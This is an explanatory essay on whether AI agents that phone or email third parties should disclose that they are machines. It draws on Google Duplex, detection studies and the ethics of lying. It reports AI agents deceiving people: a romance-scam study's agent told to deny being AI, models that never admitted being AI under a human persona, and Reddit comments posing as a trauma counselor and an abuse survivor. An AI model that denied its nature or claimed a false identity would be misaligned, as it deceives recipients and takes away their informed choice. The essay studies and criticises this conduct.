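# Should AI agents disclose that they are not human when contacting third parties?

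## What happens when an AI agent contacts someone, and can that person tell?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, a telephone line or a web browser, with little supervision. The person or organisation that gives it the task is its user. Many tasks involve contacting someone else, such as phoning a restaurant, writing to a stranger, or arguing with a shop about a refund. The person contacted, the recipient, did not choose to deal with an AI and may not know they are doing so. Since Google demonstrated a phone-calling system in 2018, people have publicly disputed whether an agent should have to say that it is an AI, and whether it should also have to say for whom it acts.

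Most of the relevant laws and experiments concern businesses that use bots to talk to their own customers. But when an agent acts for a private user, it is often the customer who uses the bot and a worker at the business who answers the phone.

### From the instruction to the report back

Google says a user of its price-checking service searches for a business such as a pet groomer or car mechanic, taps a button marked "Have AI check pricing", and fills in a form with the job and preferred time. Google then phones several nearby businesses, without the user hearing the calls, and emails the user their quotes, usually after about half an hour.

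Other services involve the user more. Google's Call for Me works through phone menus, waits on hold and talks to the business while the user follows a live transcript and can take over (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*). CALL-E, a calling tool that other agents can use, places a call only after the user has approved the exact plan for it, according to its maker's announcement (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls*).

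After the user gives an instruction, either the product's design or the agent determines which channel to use. Google's price checker can only phone, while a general-purpose agent with a mailbox, a browser and a calling tool may choose for itself. The channel determines how much the recipient can notice. The agent's opening words are its first chance to say what it is. The recipient then answers, asks a question, or hangs up, and the agent reports to its user. The recipient normally doesn't get a copy of that report, so they can't correct it.

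Three contacts will serve as examples throughout, each made for a private user.

When an AI agent phones a restaurant or a tradesman to make a booking, the person who answers hears a voice, its timing and its words, and may see a phone number. The call is short, and the person is probably busy.

When an agent sends a cold email, the recipient has never heard of the user and sees a sender's name, an address and some text. If the agent works from the user's own mailbox, the name and address are the user's, and nothing visible in the message shows whether a person or an agent wrote it.

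In the refund dispute, an agent argues with a company's support staff by chat or phone. The employee has an order number and a customer account, so the company knows who the customer is but not whether the customer is the one typing or speaking. Very fast replies or unusual persistence might be a hint, though some customers also behave this way.

"Disclosure" can mean several things in these cases:

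- Upfront disclosure: the agent says that it is an AI at the start of the contact, without being asked.
- Disclosure on request: the agent says that it is an AI only when the recipient asks.
- Disclosure of the user: the agent says on whose behalf it is acting.
- Machine-readable identification: the agent gives a signal that software can check, such as a signed credential or a browser identification string, but that a person does not normally see.

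An agent can do any of these without the others. For example, it can book a table "for Maria Jensen", which names the user, without disclosing that it is a machine. It can also say "this is an automated service" without saying whom it is calling for.

### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for users of its digital assistant. In *Google Duplex*, two of the company's engineers, Leviathan and Matias (2018), explained how they had made it sound natural. Duplex put "hmm"s and "uh"s into its speech, partly to signal that it was still processing, as people do when they gather their thoughts. It answered a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second, and sometimes waited longer than it needed to before replying to a complicated sentence. It could handle only a few narrow kinds of task, and it passed calls it could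 not complete to a human operator. On transparency, the engineers wrote that they wanted "to be clear about the intent of the call" and would experiment with how to do it, but a caller can state its intent without disclosing that it is a machine.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of such calls at the company's developer conference. The staff who answered apparently had no idea that they were talking to a machine. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying". She objected that the system did not say it was a bot and that Google had added the hesitations "to deceive the human on the other end". Two days after the announcement, Google replied that it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and that the audience had seen only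 an early demo.

When Google showed Duplex to reporters in late June, the system now opened by introducing itself as Google's automated booking service and saying it would record the call. One reporter, playing the restaurant, objected to the recording. Duplex offered a call back on an unrecorded line, and a human operator called within minutes to finish the booking. Duplex still said "um", which shows that a system can hesitate like a person and still disclose that it is a machine.

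### How current agents introduce themselves

Google still uses Duplex. Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, says that it powers the calls Google makes to ask shops whether a product is in stock, while a newer Gemini model chooses the shops, suggests questions and summarises the answers. The user answers a short list of questions and receives a summary by text or email (Google, 2025).

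By its own account, Google appears to have kept its promise. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reported in July 2025 that, according to Google, each price-checking call begins with an announcement that it is an automated system from Google speaking on behalf of a user. Google's guide for business owners, *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts*, gives sample openings that include the words "This is an automated service" and a notice of recording. Those samples come from calls Google makes for its own purposes, to check opening hours or ask about vegetarian dishes, so they are only indirect evidence of what a restaurant hears when a customer has asked for a table. Google tells businesses that it monitors and records calls made on behalf of customers, and that a business can opt out by saying so on the phone. It offers automated calls for bookings, waiting times and price checks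 only in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

The word "automated" is accurate, but a restaurant host used to recorded messages may expect a menu of buttons rather than something that can hold a conversation. From "on behalf of a user", the host learns that there is a customer but not who it is. Google warns users that it may pass on their names with the request, so the host may learn the name later in the call. In the terms above, Google promises upfront disclosure and a partial disclosure of the user.

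Google is no longer the only company with an AI agent that makes phone calls. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse can make appointments and reservations by phone and wait on hold for paying subscribers. *Yelp’s new AI assistant will call restaurants for you* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an assistant from the restaurant-review company that phones restaurants and texts the user the waiting time. Some firms in this market have no reason to want their calls recognised as AI. In LiveNews.co.nz, the chief executive of AI Rudder, which makes CALL-E, gave the example of a restaurant host who murmurs "mm-hmm" in agreement. A badly built agent stops in mid-sentence as if she had asked something, then interrupts while she is still checking the diary, "so she knows she's talking to AI and hangs up". This is a sales pitch, not evidence of how often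 hosts hang up, but it shows a vendor treating recognition as a problem to fix. Better timing also helps the host, and an agent with good timing can still announce that it is an AI.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the general-purpose agents that would send a cold email or pursue a refund through a browser. It covers 30 products chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things in its environment, and handle loosely specified tasks. Each also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skill, and prominent, as judged by search traffic, a developer valuation of at least a billion dollars, or the developer's standing. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications, five were browser agents, and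 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. One field recorded whether the agent identifies itself as an AI to people other than its user. The researchers relied on public material, such as documentation, demos and terms of use, as it stood at the end of 2025, and did not test the agents' behavior. They sent each company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections, but the developers of only four of the 30 products replied substantively.

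The researchers found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues' conclusion that most agents don't disclose their AI nature by default goes further than their method allows, because their coding rules separate "None found", meaning no public information, from "None", meaning confirmed absence. An agent among the 21 might sign every email as an AI without any web page mentioning it. A company can also document a disclosure that its agent then leaves out. Even a completed entry may rest on weak evidence. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers cite a usage policy that forbids customers to pass Claude off as a human, and infer that products built on Claude must not hide what they are. That policy applies to customers and is little evidence of what the agent writes in an email.

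The figure still shows that, for 21 prominent products, a recipient or regulator could not have looked up in advance whether the agent would identify itself. It is less clear how far this applies to private users. The 13 business platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent, which is the familiar case of a company's bot. The selection rules also exclude single-purpose products, such as a dedicated booking caller, and the calling services of autumn 2026 came too late to be included.

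### Can people tell unaided?

If recipients could always spot an AI, disclosure would matter much less, and EU law exempts cases where the AI is obvious. Researchers usually use the Turing test to measure how well people can spot one. A judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to pick the human.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyzes 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked which one was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same persona, in 56%. Without the persona, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36% and LLaMa-3.1 in 38%, even though both models were still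 told to convince the judge that they were human. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

The drop from 73% to 36% matters for ordinary agents because a user doesn't need to give an agent a persona to email someone about a second-hand sofa, and an agent without one may be easier to spot. However, an agent that writes from a user's mailbox takes on a real person's name and circumstances, which is a kind of persona. The judges also had an advantage over recipients, because they knew that exactly one partner was a machine and their only task was to identify it. Even so, they asked a partner outright whether it was human in only 19% of games. A support worker processing refund claims has less reason to ask, so a rule requiring disclosure on request would probably rarely apply.

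Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found something similar in Finnish. They ran 36 games in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They expected Finnish judges to catch it, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the final judgements, 47% were right, 44% were wrong and 8% were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce. Half the judges started by looking at style, which misled them because they took colloquial wording as a sign of a human and the model could write colloquially. This is a problem for the reader of a cold email, who has little besides style to judge by.

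In both experiments the judge could compare the machine with a person, but someone contacted by an agent has only one correspondent. The large test closest to that situation is an older online game, which *Who are you?* (2026) summarises. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a human or a bot and then said which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

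AI voices have been easier to detect. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded short conversations between 28 volunteers and nine AI voice systems and played them to 397 listeners, who made 2,968 judgements by September 2025. Listeners judged the AI systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human up to 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems kept track of the conversation well enough, but they were recognisable by their rhythm and their lack of breaths and fillers such as "um", sounds that Google had added to Duplex. Listeners who knew AI well were right in 79% of cases and those who knew it least in 64%, so a restaurant host's chance of recognising an AI caller may depend on how well the host knows AI.

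Li and colleagues evened out the pauses in the study's recordings, which removed a clue that a live call might offer. In pilot runs, the systems also often volunteered that they were AI assistants, so the researchers had to instruct some of them not to and discarded the conversations in which they did so anyway. Without those instructions and exclusions, those systems would have been even easier to identify.

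A more recent comparison, *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), used telephone-quality sound. Six commercial speech systems spoke 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. To compare actors with machines, 99 listeners heard both versions of a line in succession and said which sounded more like a real person. They chose the machine in 19% of trials. Another 100 listeners said which they would rather talk to, and chose the machine in 36% of trials; the most popular system matched the actors. Listeners in the study judged single lines with a human voice for comparison, whereas someone who answers a booking call hears only one voice, over a noisy line, and has no reason to listen for anything odd.

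That lack of suspicion is the hardest condition to reproduce, since asking people whether they are talking to an AI plants the idea. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, avoided this by deceiving their participants, with an ethics board's approval. They were studying romance scams, in which a stranger builds trust by text message over weeks before asking for money. The 22 people who completed the study each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were human. One partner was an AI agent that the researchers had given typing delays, small typos, a life story and an instruction to deny being an AI.

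On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the participants with an AI partner, 46% complied, compared with 18% of those with a human partner, or about ten people and four. Participants also rated the AI partner as more trustworthy. The compliance gap is less reliable than it looks, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different pretext, so some of the difference may come from the apps. The human partners were also university staff with six hours' training. And a week of friendly conversation is very different from a call to book a restaurant table, where the agent doesn't need the host to like it.

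Gressel and colleagues report only that "some participants" briefly doubted their partner was human, usually because the partner seemed to know so much. Nearly all of them decided that the partner was human after all. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed its excuse that it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this. Yet after the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. The question was also much easier by then, because participants knew that one partner was an AI and had a week of messages from a human to compare it with.

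## Does an agent deceive people by not saying what it is?

Critics of the first Duplex demonstration called it deceptive, but people use that word for several different acts. An agent can deny being an AI when the recipient asks, give a false human identity, or use cues that suggest a human, such as a name, hesitations or typing delays. It can also do its task without saying what it is, which is harder to judge than a flat denial.

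### Lying, misleading and withholding

The most widely accepted definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) is telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. A person can deceive without lying, through a disguise, a true but misleading remark, or silence. A lie doesn't have to be believed to count as a lie, but deception occurs only if someone acquires a false belief or keeps one they would otherwise have lost.

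Denying being an AI fits the definition of a lie, at least if someone behind the agent wants the recipient to believe the denial. Developers have easily gotten models to do this. Gressel and colleagues gave three models, all now old, the human persona from their romance-scam study and asked each one questions such as "Are you a bot?" 100 times. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

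An evasive answer can deceive people. When the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status (Walsh, 2015, *Turing's Red Flag*). That reply wasn't a lie, and hardly anyone took Siri for a person. But a more fluent agent would be deceiving a recipient if it gave the same reply to keep them believing it was human.

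An agent that says "this is Anna" when there is no Anna has also made a false statement. The case is less clear when the agent gives the user's name. If it books a table by saying "Hi, it's Maria Jensen", it misstates who is speaking but correctly identifies the customer. Some untruths deceive nobody because both sides understand what is meant, as when the servant in the encyclopedia's example tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". If every restaurant host knew that agents book in the customer's name, "it's Maria Jensen" might deceive nobody either. At present, a host would probably believe she was talking to Maria.

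Hesitations and typing delays can deceive people, as an unmarried person can by wearing a wedding ring, though they aren't lies because they aren't statements. Whether they deceive depends largely on their purpose. Google kept Duplex's "um" even after adding a disclosure, whereas the typing delays in the romance-scam study were meant to make the agent pass for a person. A reasonable test is whether the designer would keep the cue in an agent that had already disclosed it was an AI.

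Philosophers disagree about whether silence can deceive. Some distinguish keeping a person in the dark from deceiving them, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Others hold that a person who knowingly allows someone to acquire or keep a false belief deceives them by omission. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberate withholding as deception where the uninformed person "is misled into drawing a false conclusion". On any of these views, an agent that does not say what it is may deceive a recipient who takes it for a human, but not one who has no belief about what it is.

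These definitions rely on belief and intention, and it is disputed whether an AI has either. One response is to define deception by behaviour. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate on behalf of employees, counts any systematic attempt to cause a false belief as deception, whatever the agent intends. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a similar definition that covers "strategic omission" but still includes the word "intentionally".

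The other response is to look at what the people behind the agent intend. In the encyclopedia's example, someone lies to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine. In the same way, a user who tells an agent to deny being an AI is lying through it. This reasoning works less well when the agent is merely silent about what it is, because a user who says only "book me a table for two" probably has no intention about what the host believes. If anyone has chosen to leave the host with a false belief, it is the developer who decided what the agent says when it opens a call.

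### When silence exploits an assumption

Silence deceives only if the recipient assumes that the caller is human and the agent or its maker takes advantage of that assumption. One way to check for advantage is to ask whether the recipient would have acted differently had they known. Suppose a restaurant host mistakes a silent agent for a person and takes its booking. The agent got the booking through her mistake if she would have hung up on an AI, but not if she would have taken the booking anyway.

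Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) offer a more general test in *Honesty and Its Limits*. They call an act honest if it gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in the purpose of the exchange. A speaker can therefore be dishonest without saying anything false. Their example is St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors, who didn't recognise him, asked where Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed past. But a therapist who keeps personal opinions from a patient isn't dishonest, because the patient doesn't need them for the purpose of the conversation.

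By this test, the cold email differs from the booking call and the refund dispute. A host can agree on a time and a number of people without knowing what is calling. In a refund dispute, the company needs to know whether the customer is entitled to the money, which doesn't depend on who is typing. But people often answer a stranger's email asking for career advice largely because they believe a person took the trouble to write to them, and an agent that sends two hundred such emails for one user has taken very little trouble.

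The stakes can rise partway through even a routine restaurant booking. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that speakers must consider how much the listener has at stake, and whether the listener would still rely on what they say if they knew how good the evidence was. Suppose the host asks whether anyone in the party has a nut allergy, and the agent says no because its user never mentioned one. The host would treat that answer differently if she knew that software had assumed it.

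The paper itself suggests that honesty applies only to AI systems that people can aptly treat as persons. It adds that society has not yet settled the social roles of AI systems, so the norms are unclear. This seems right for agents, since people have not agreed whether an agent that phones a restaurant is more like a representative or a device for transmitting messages.

The assumption that callers are human may also weaken. A restaurant host in 2018 had no reason to suspect that a chatty caller was a machine, but a host in 2026 may already have had calls from several companies' agents. If she comes to believe that half of all callers are AI, an agent that doesn't say what it is leaves her unsure but not deceived, so the charge of deception is much weaker. False names and human cues then become more serious, because they would lead her to believe wrongly that the caller is human.

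If a disclosure rule led most agents to announce themselves, hosts would reasonably assume that any caller who didn't was human, and an agent that kept quiet would deceive them more effectively than it does now. The assumption that one is dealing with a human is also unlikely to weaken at the same rate everywhere. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* describes online communities banning bots to remain "human spaces", and their members have good reason to keep assuming they are talking to people.

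### The right to decide whether to engage

The arguments for a duty to disclose don't all depend on showing that silence deceives. One starts from the recipient's freedom to refuse:

1. People may decide whether to spend time on a stranger's request, and on what terms.
2. To decide properly, they need the facts that would change their decision.
3. For many people, learning that the caller is a machine would change it.
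4. So an agent should disclose this before it asks for anything.

The third premise is a question for experiments, which are discussed later. The second premise is too strong. A recipient might also hang up on learning a caller's religion or nationality, but hardly anyone thinks callers must disclose those. The best reply is that people keep such facts private to protect themselves from prejudice, and software has no such interest of its own. But the user might, for example if they use an agent because of a speech impairment, so the reply doesn't cover every case.

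A more common objection is that for most errands it doesn't matter what the caller is. The diners will turn up and pay whether Maria or her agent made the call. Even strong supporters of disclosure accept this for some calls. Margot Saunders and Carolyn Carter, writing for US consumer groups to the federal communications regulator, said that AI makes no difference in a simple appointment reminder, because a human administrator has determined the words and the recipient doesn't have to reply (Saunders and Carter, 2024, *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*). They wanted disclosure at the start of interactive calls, in which an AI asks and answers questions, because those can leave recipients confused about whether they are talking to a human. They were mostly thinking of businesses such as debt collectors calling consumers, but a booking call for a private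 user is also interactive, so their reason for disclosure would apply to it too.

Who judges relevance also matters. The user wants the table or the refund, and the developer wants the agent to succeed, so both have a reason to find it irrelevant that the agent isn't human. The recipient has no such bias but can't judge the relevance of a fact without knowing it. Disclosure on request doesn't solve this, since a host who suspects nothing won't ask. The remaining options are a general rule for whole classes of contact, such as Saunders and Carter's, or telling recipients every time and letting them decide. Telling them takes only a few seconds if they don't care, but if they do, the user may lose the booking. Whether that is fair depends partly on who the user is.

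### Knowing how far to trust the caller

Another argument concerns what recipients do with the information they get:

1. People decide how far to rely on a speaker partly by what they take the speaker to be.
2. AI agents make different mistakes from people.
3. So a recipient who takes an agent for a person will trust some of its statements too much and others too little.

If an agent deceives people by not saying what it is, whoever sends it should correct their belief that it is human. Walsh used this kind of reasoning to propose a "Turing Red Flag" law, named after the British act of 1865 that made someone walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Under his law, designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". The other agent may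 also be a machine. In one of his examples, a user sends a bot to negotiate for a car, and the dealer's bot must not pass itself off as a human.

Most of Walsh's reasons for disclosure are practical. A driver following a self-driving car in fog can leave a smaller gap if she knows that its radar can detect the road ahead. People also tend to overestimate what machines can do, which may cause accidents.

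A host can't tell from the label "AI" whether an agent is reliable, because the label covers so many different systems. The agent may well be more accurate than the customer would have been, but a host who hears "automated" and thinks of a phone menu could trust it less than she should. Walsh partly anticipated this when he wrote that if self-driving cars became better drivers than humans, we might want to mark the human-driven ones, which his law would also do.

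I think a better reply is the weaker claim that the label alone won't give a host the right level of trust, but will help her decide what to check. She can ask to hear about allergies from the customer directly, or ask for a text message confirming the booking. This argument for disclosure is strongest when the agent states facts that the recipient will act on, and rather weak when it only asks the price of an oil change.

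Britain withdrew its red flag law in 1896, and Walsh accepted that society might repeal his once AI systems became the norm. He argued for caution while they were rare. Agents that phone people are becoming more common, but recipients have had little time to adjust.

### If nobody can trust that a caller is human

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Dennett, 2023) that AI that passes for human threatens democracy, because democracy needs the informed consent of the governed and these systems would let the powerful control people's attention. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw making them. He also wanted the harshest penalties morality permits, short of death, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the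 Cognitive Elite?*.

Dennett compared these systems with counterfeit money, and the comparison suggests an argument that applies to private agents too:

1. Phone calls and letters work partly because people presume that there is a person at the other end.
2. Each agent that passes for a person weakens this presumption a little for everyone.
3. The user gets the benefit of the call, while other callers and recipients bear most of this cost.
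4. So users and developers will conceal too much if the choice is left to them, and a general duty is justified.

An obvious objection is that an agent booking dinner without disclosing what it is is far less serious than the end of democracy. The comparison with counterfeit money is also imperfect, because a forged note is worthless to the shopkeeper who accepts it, while an agent's booking brings a restaurant real diners. And the people Dennett feared most would ignore a duty to disclose. Their agents would pass as human more easily if everyone else complied.

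The first two points show that the harm in an ordinary booking is small and comes from the loss of the presumption, not from the transaction. They don't show that it stays small over millions of calls. The third point is harder to answer. Laws against forgery are useful even though forgers break them, but only because shops and banks can often detect forged notes. If recipients can't detect an agent that doesn't say what it is, the case for a duty to disclose depends on whether someone else can.

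The legal scholar Frank Pasquale would go further than disclosure. The second of the four "new laws of robotics" in his 2020 book is that AI systems should not counterfeit humanity. He had already used Duplex's undisclosed calls as an example, according to The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019). But Brooklyn Law School's *Humanizing Automation* (2021) reads the rule as an attack on humanlike social robots in general, which suggests that disclosure might not be enough. If Duplex identifies itself as an AI and then says "um", it complies with the second part of Walsh's law, but it is doubtful that it complies with the first part or with Pasquale's rule.

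Pasquale's fourth law is that AI systems should always indicate their creators, controllers and owners, as listed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Humanizing Automation*. For an agent acting for a private person, the controller is presumably the user, so the agent would have to say who its user is. For a tradesman deciding whether to hold a slot open, that may well matter more than whether the caller is a machine, because he needs someone to ring if nobody is home when he arrives.

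### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. According to the researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models drafted 16 replies to each post and another model picked the best. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and it was posted after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. For some posts, the models were also given another model's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's posting history.

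Replies that used these profiles earned a delta 18% of the time, generic AI replies 17%, and human replies 3%. The researchers said that users never voiced suspicion that an AI had written the AI replies. But none of the three versions they tested disclosed that it was an AI, so the experiment can't show how much of their success depended on concealment.

The comments also made false claims about who was writing them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another as a trauma counselor. A researcher had approved each comment, so whether these claims were deceptive doesn't depend on whether a machine can lie. An AI that discloses what it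 is still makes a false statement if it says it has counseled abuse victims. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise conclude that disclosure rules alone are not enough.

The comments that didn't claim a false identity probably deceived people too. The forum bans undisclosed AI, so its members had more reason than most people to assume they were arguing with a human. An agent that a private user sent to argue for them in the same forum would probably deceive members in much the same way as the researchers' accounts did. Restaurants have no such rule for phone calls, which is the main reason not to treat a booking call by an undisclosed AI as a smaller version of the Reddit case.

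The forum's moderators complained of the broken rule, the false identities and the profiling of users (AI Incident Database's *META*, 2025). They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, objected to manipulating people through deception and without their consent. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). One reader commented on that article that the trust had been "misplaced to begin with". Even if that is true of Reddit as a whole, it is a poor excuse for researchers whose experiment depended on that trust.

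The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that researchers may go without consent if the risk is low, no other method would answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and they inform participants afterwards. She would also have required the moderators' permission, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk.

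Later studies obtained participants' consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also obtained informed consent, and warned people that they might see persuasive material. Neither design fully meets the Zurich researchers' aim of studying people who didn't know that anyone was observing them. But both show that a study can keep people uncertain about an AI without having it pose as a rape survivor. A private user's agent doesn't need an ethics committee's approval, so the moderators' and Gilbert's complaints apply to it but the rules for research don't.

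The university's position changed as the criticism grew. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. When the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings.

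After the moderators went public and Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, the researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The university then said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible (Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

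## How much human involvement makes a message the user's own?

An agent's silence can mislead a recipient about what it is only if she is dealing with an AI in the first place, and with email that can be unclear. Suppose Maria Jensen wants career advice from an engineer she has never met. She could use AI in at least five ways:

- She writes the email and an AI corrects the grammar.
- An AI drafts it from her notes and she edits the draft.
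- An AI drafts it and she approves it with a click.
- She gives an agent a standing instruction, such as to write to every speaker at a conference, and it sends the emails without showing them to her.
- She tells the agent only that she wants advice, and it chooses whom to write to.

The engineer is clearly dealing with an AI if an agent found him and wrote to him before Maria had heard of him, but not if an AI only corrected the commas in her message. Between these cases, the answer might depend on who wrote the words, who checked them, who will read the reply, or who is responsible for mistakes.

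### Who wrote the words

One answer is that a message belongs to whoever wrote it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply a test of this kind to the EU AI Act's requirement that providers put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. The Commission exempts grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, but not rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning.

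Writers are poor judges of how much of a text is theirs. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies, and to write others unaided. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but they remained closer to the AI's, according to software that compares writing styles. The participants nevertheless felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did.

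*Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites earlier studies in which users felt less authorship of emails as they accepted more AI suggestions, and no ownership of fully AI-generated text. But Draxler and colleagues found that writers who felt little ownership of AI text still declared themselves its authors, according to a summary in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026).

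Authorship is also the wrong test for a greeting card, which is plainly from the sender even though someone else wrote the verse. Researchers writing in PsyPost found that people felt no guilt about sending preprinted cards, because everyone understands that the sender only chose the words. But people felt as guilty about having a friend secretly write a heartfelt message as they did about using AI. So the guilt seems to come from passing off words as one's own, whether a person or a machine wrote them. People also felt less guilty when the recipient was only an acquaintance, so Maria might not feel bad about sending a stranger an AI draft.

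### What recipients make of AI help

In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people real profiles of Airbnb hosts. When participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and people had written the others, they had less trust in the ones they suspected were AI-generated. That finding started a line of research on AI-assisted messages between people, but most of it only compares messages written with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI involvement it takes for recipients to mind.

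Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, compared degrees of AI help. They showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, then told them who had written it. On a seven-point scale, trust in the sender of the work email averaged 5.5 when people were told he had written it alone and 5.4 when told an AI had helped him refine it, a difference small enough to be chance. Trust fell to 4.1 when they were told an AI had written the email without his assistance or oversight. For the social media post, even partial help lowered trust, from 5.6 to 4.8.

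In a work email, recipients seem to accept AI help when the user edits. The study can't show whether they object to an AI writing the words or to nobody checking them, because the fully AI-written email differed in both ways. Click approval, where an AI writes the message and a person checks it, falls between the conditions that Sahebi and colleagues tested.

People may also care less about AI help when they act on a message than when they rate its sender. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,637 people who played a game for real money. One player wrote a message asking for a second player's trust, either alone or with software that suggested text. The second player then chose how much of a sum to send, the experimenters tripled it, and the writer decided how much to return. The AI help made little or no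 difference to how much money the second player sent, whether or not the message disclosed it. Second players sent slightly less when a larger share of the message was AI text, but most writers used either almost no AI text or almost only AI text, so the experiments are weak evidence about messages that mix the two more evenly.

Ratings of character changed much more in Zhu and Molnar (2025), *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. They had 647 people read an email from "Alex", which was a thank-you note, one of two job applications, or feedback on a project. People who learned that Alex had generated the entire email with AI and changed nothing rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower on traits such as sincerity and diligence than people who believed that Alex had written every word. People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as if the email were human-written, even though 46% of the participants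 had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Molnar reported in The Conversation that, over two experiments with more than 1,300 people, even heavy users of AI tended to assume that a person had written the message.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 399 people. The label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" made the sender of an apology or a thank-you seem less warm, but it had no such effect when the message was a boast or blamed the reader. The researchers conclude that people treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, not as evidence that the sender is cold.

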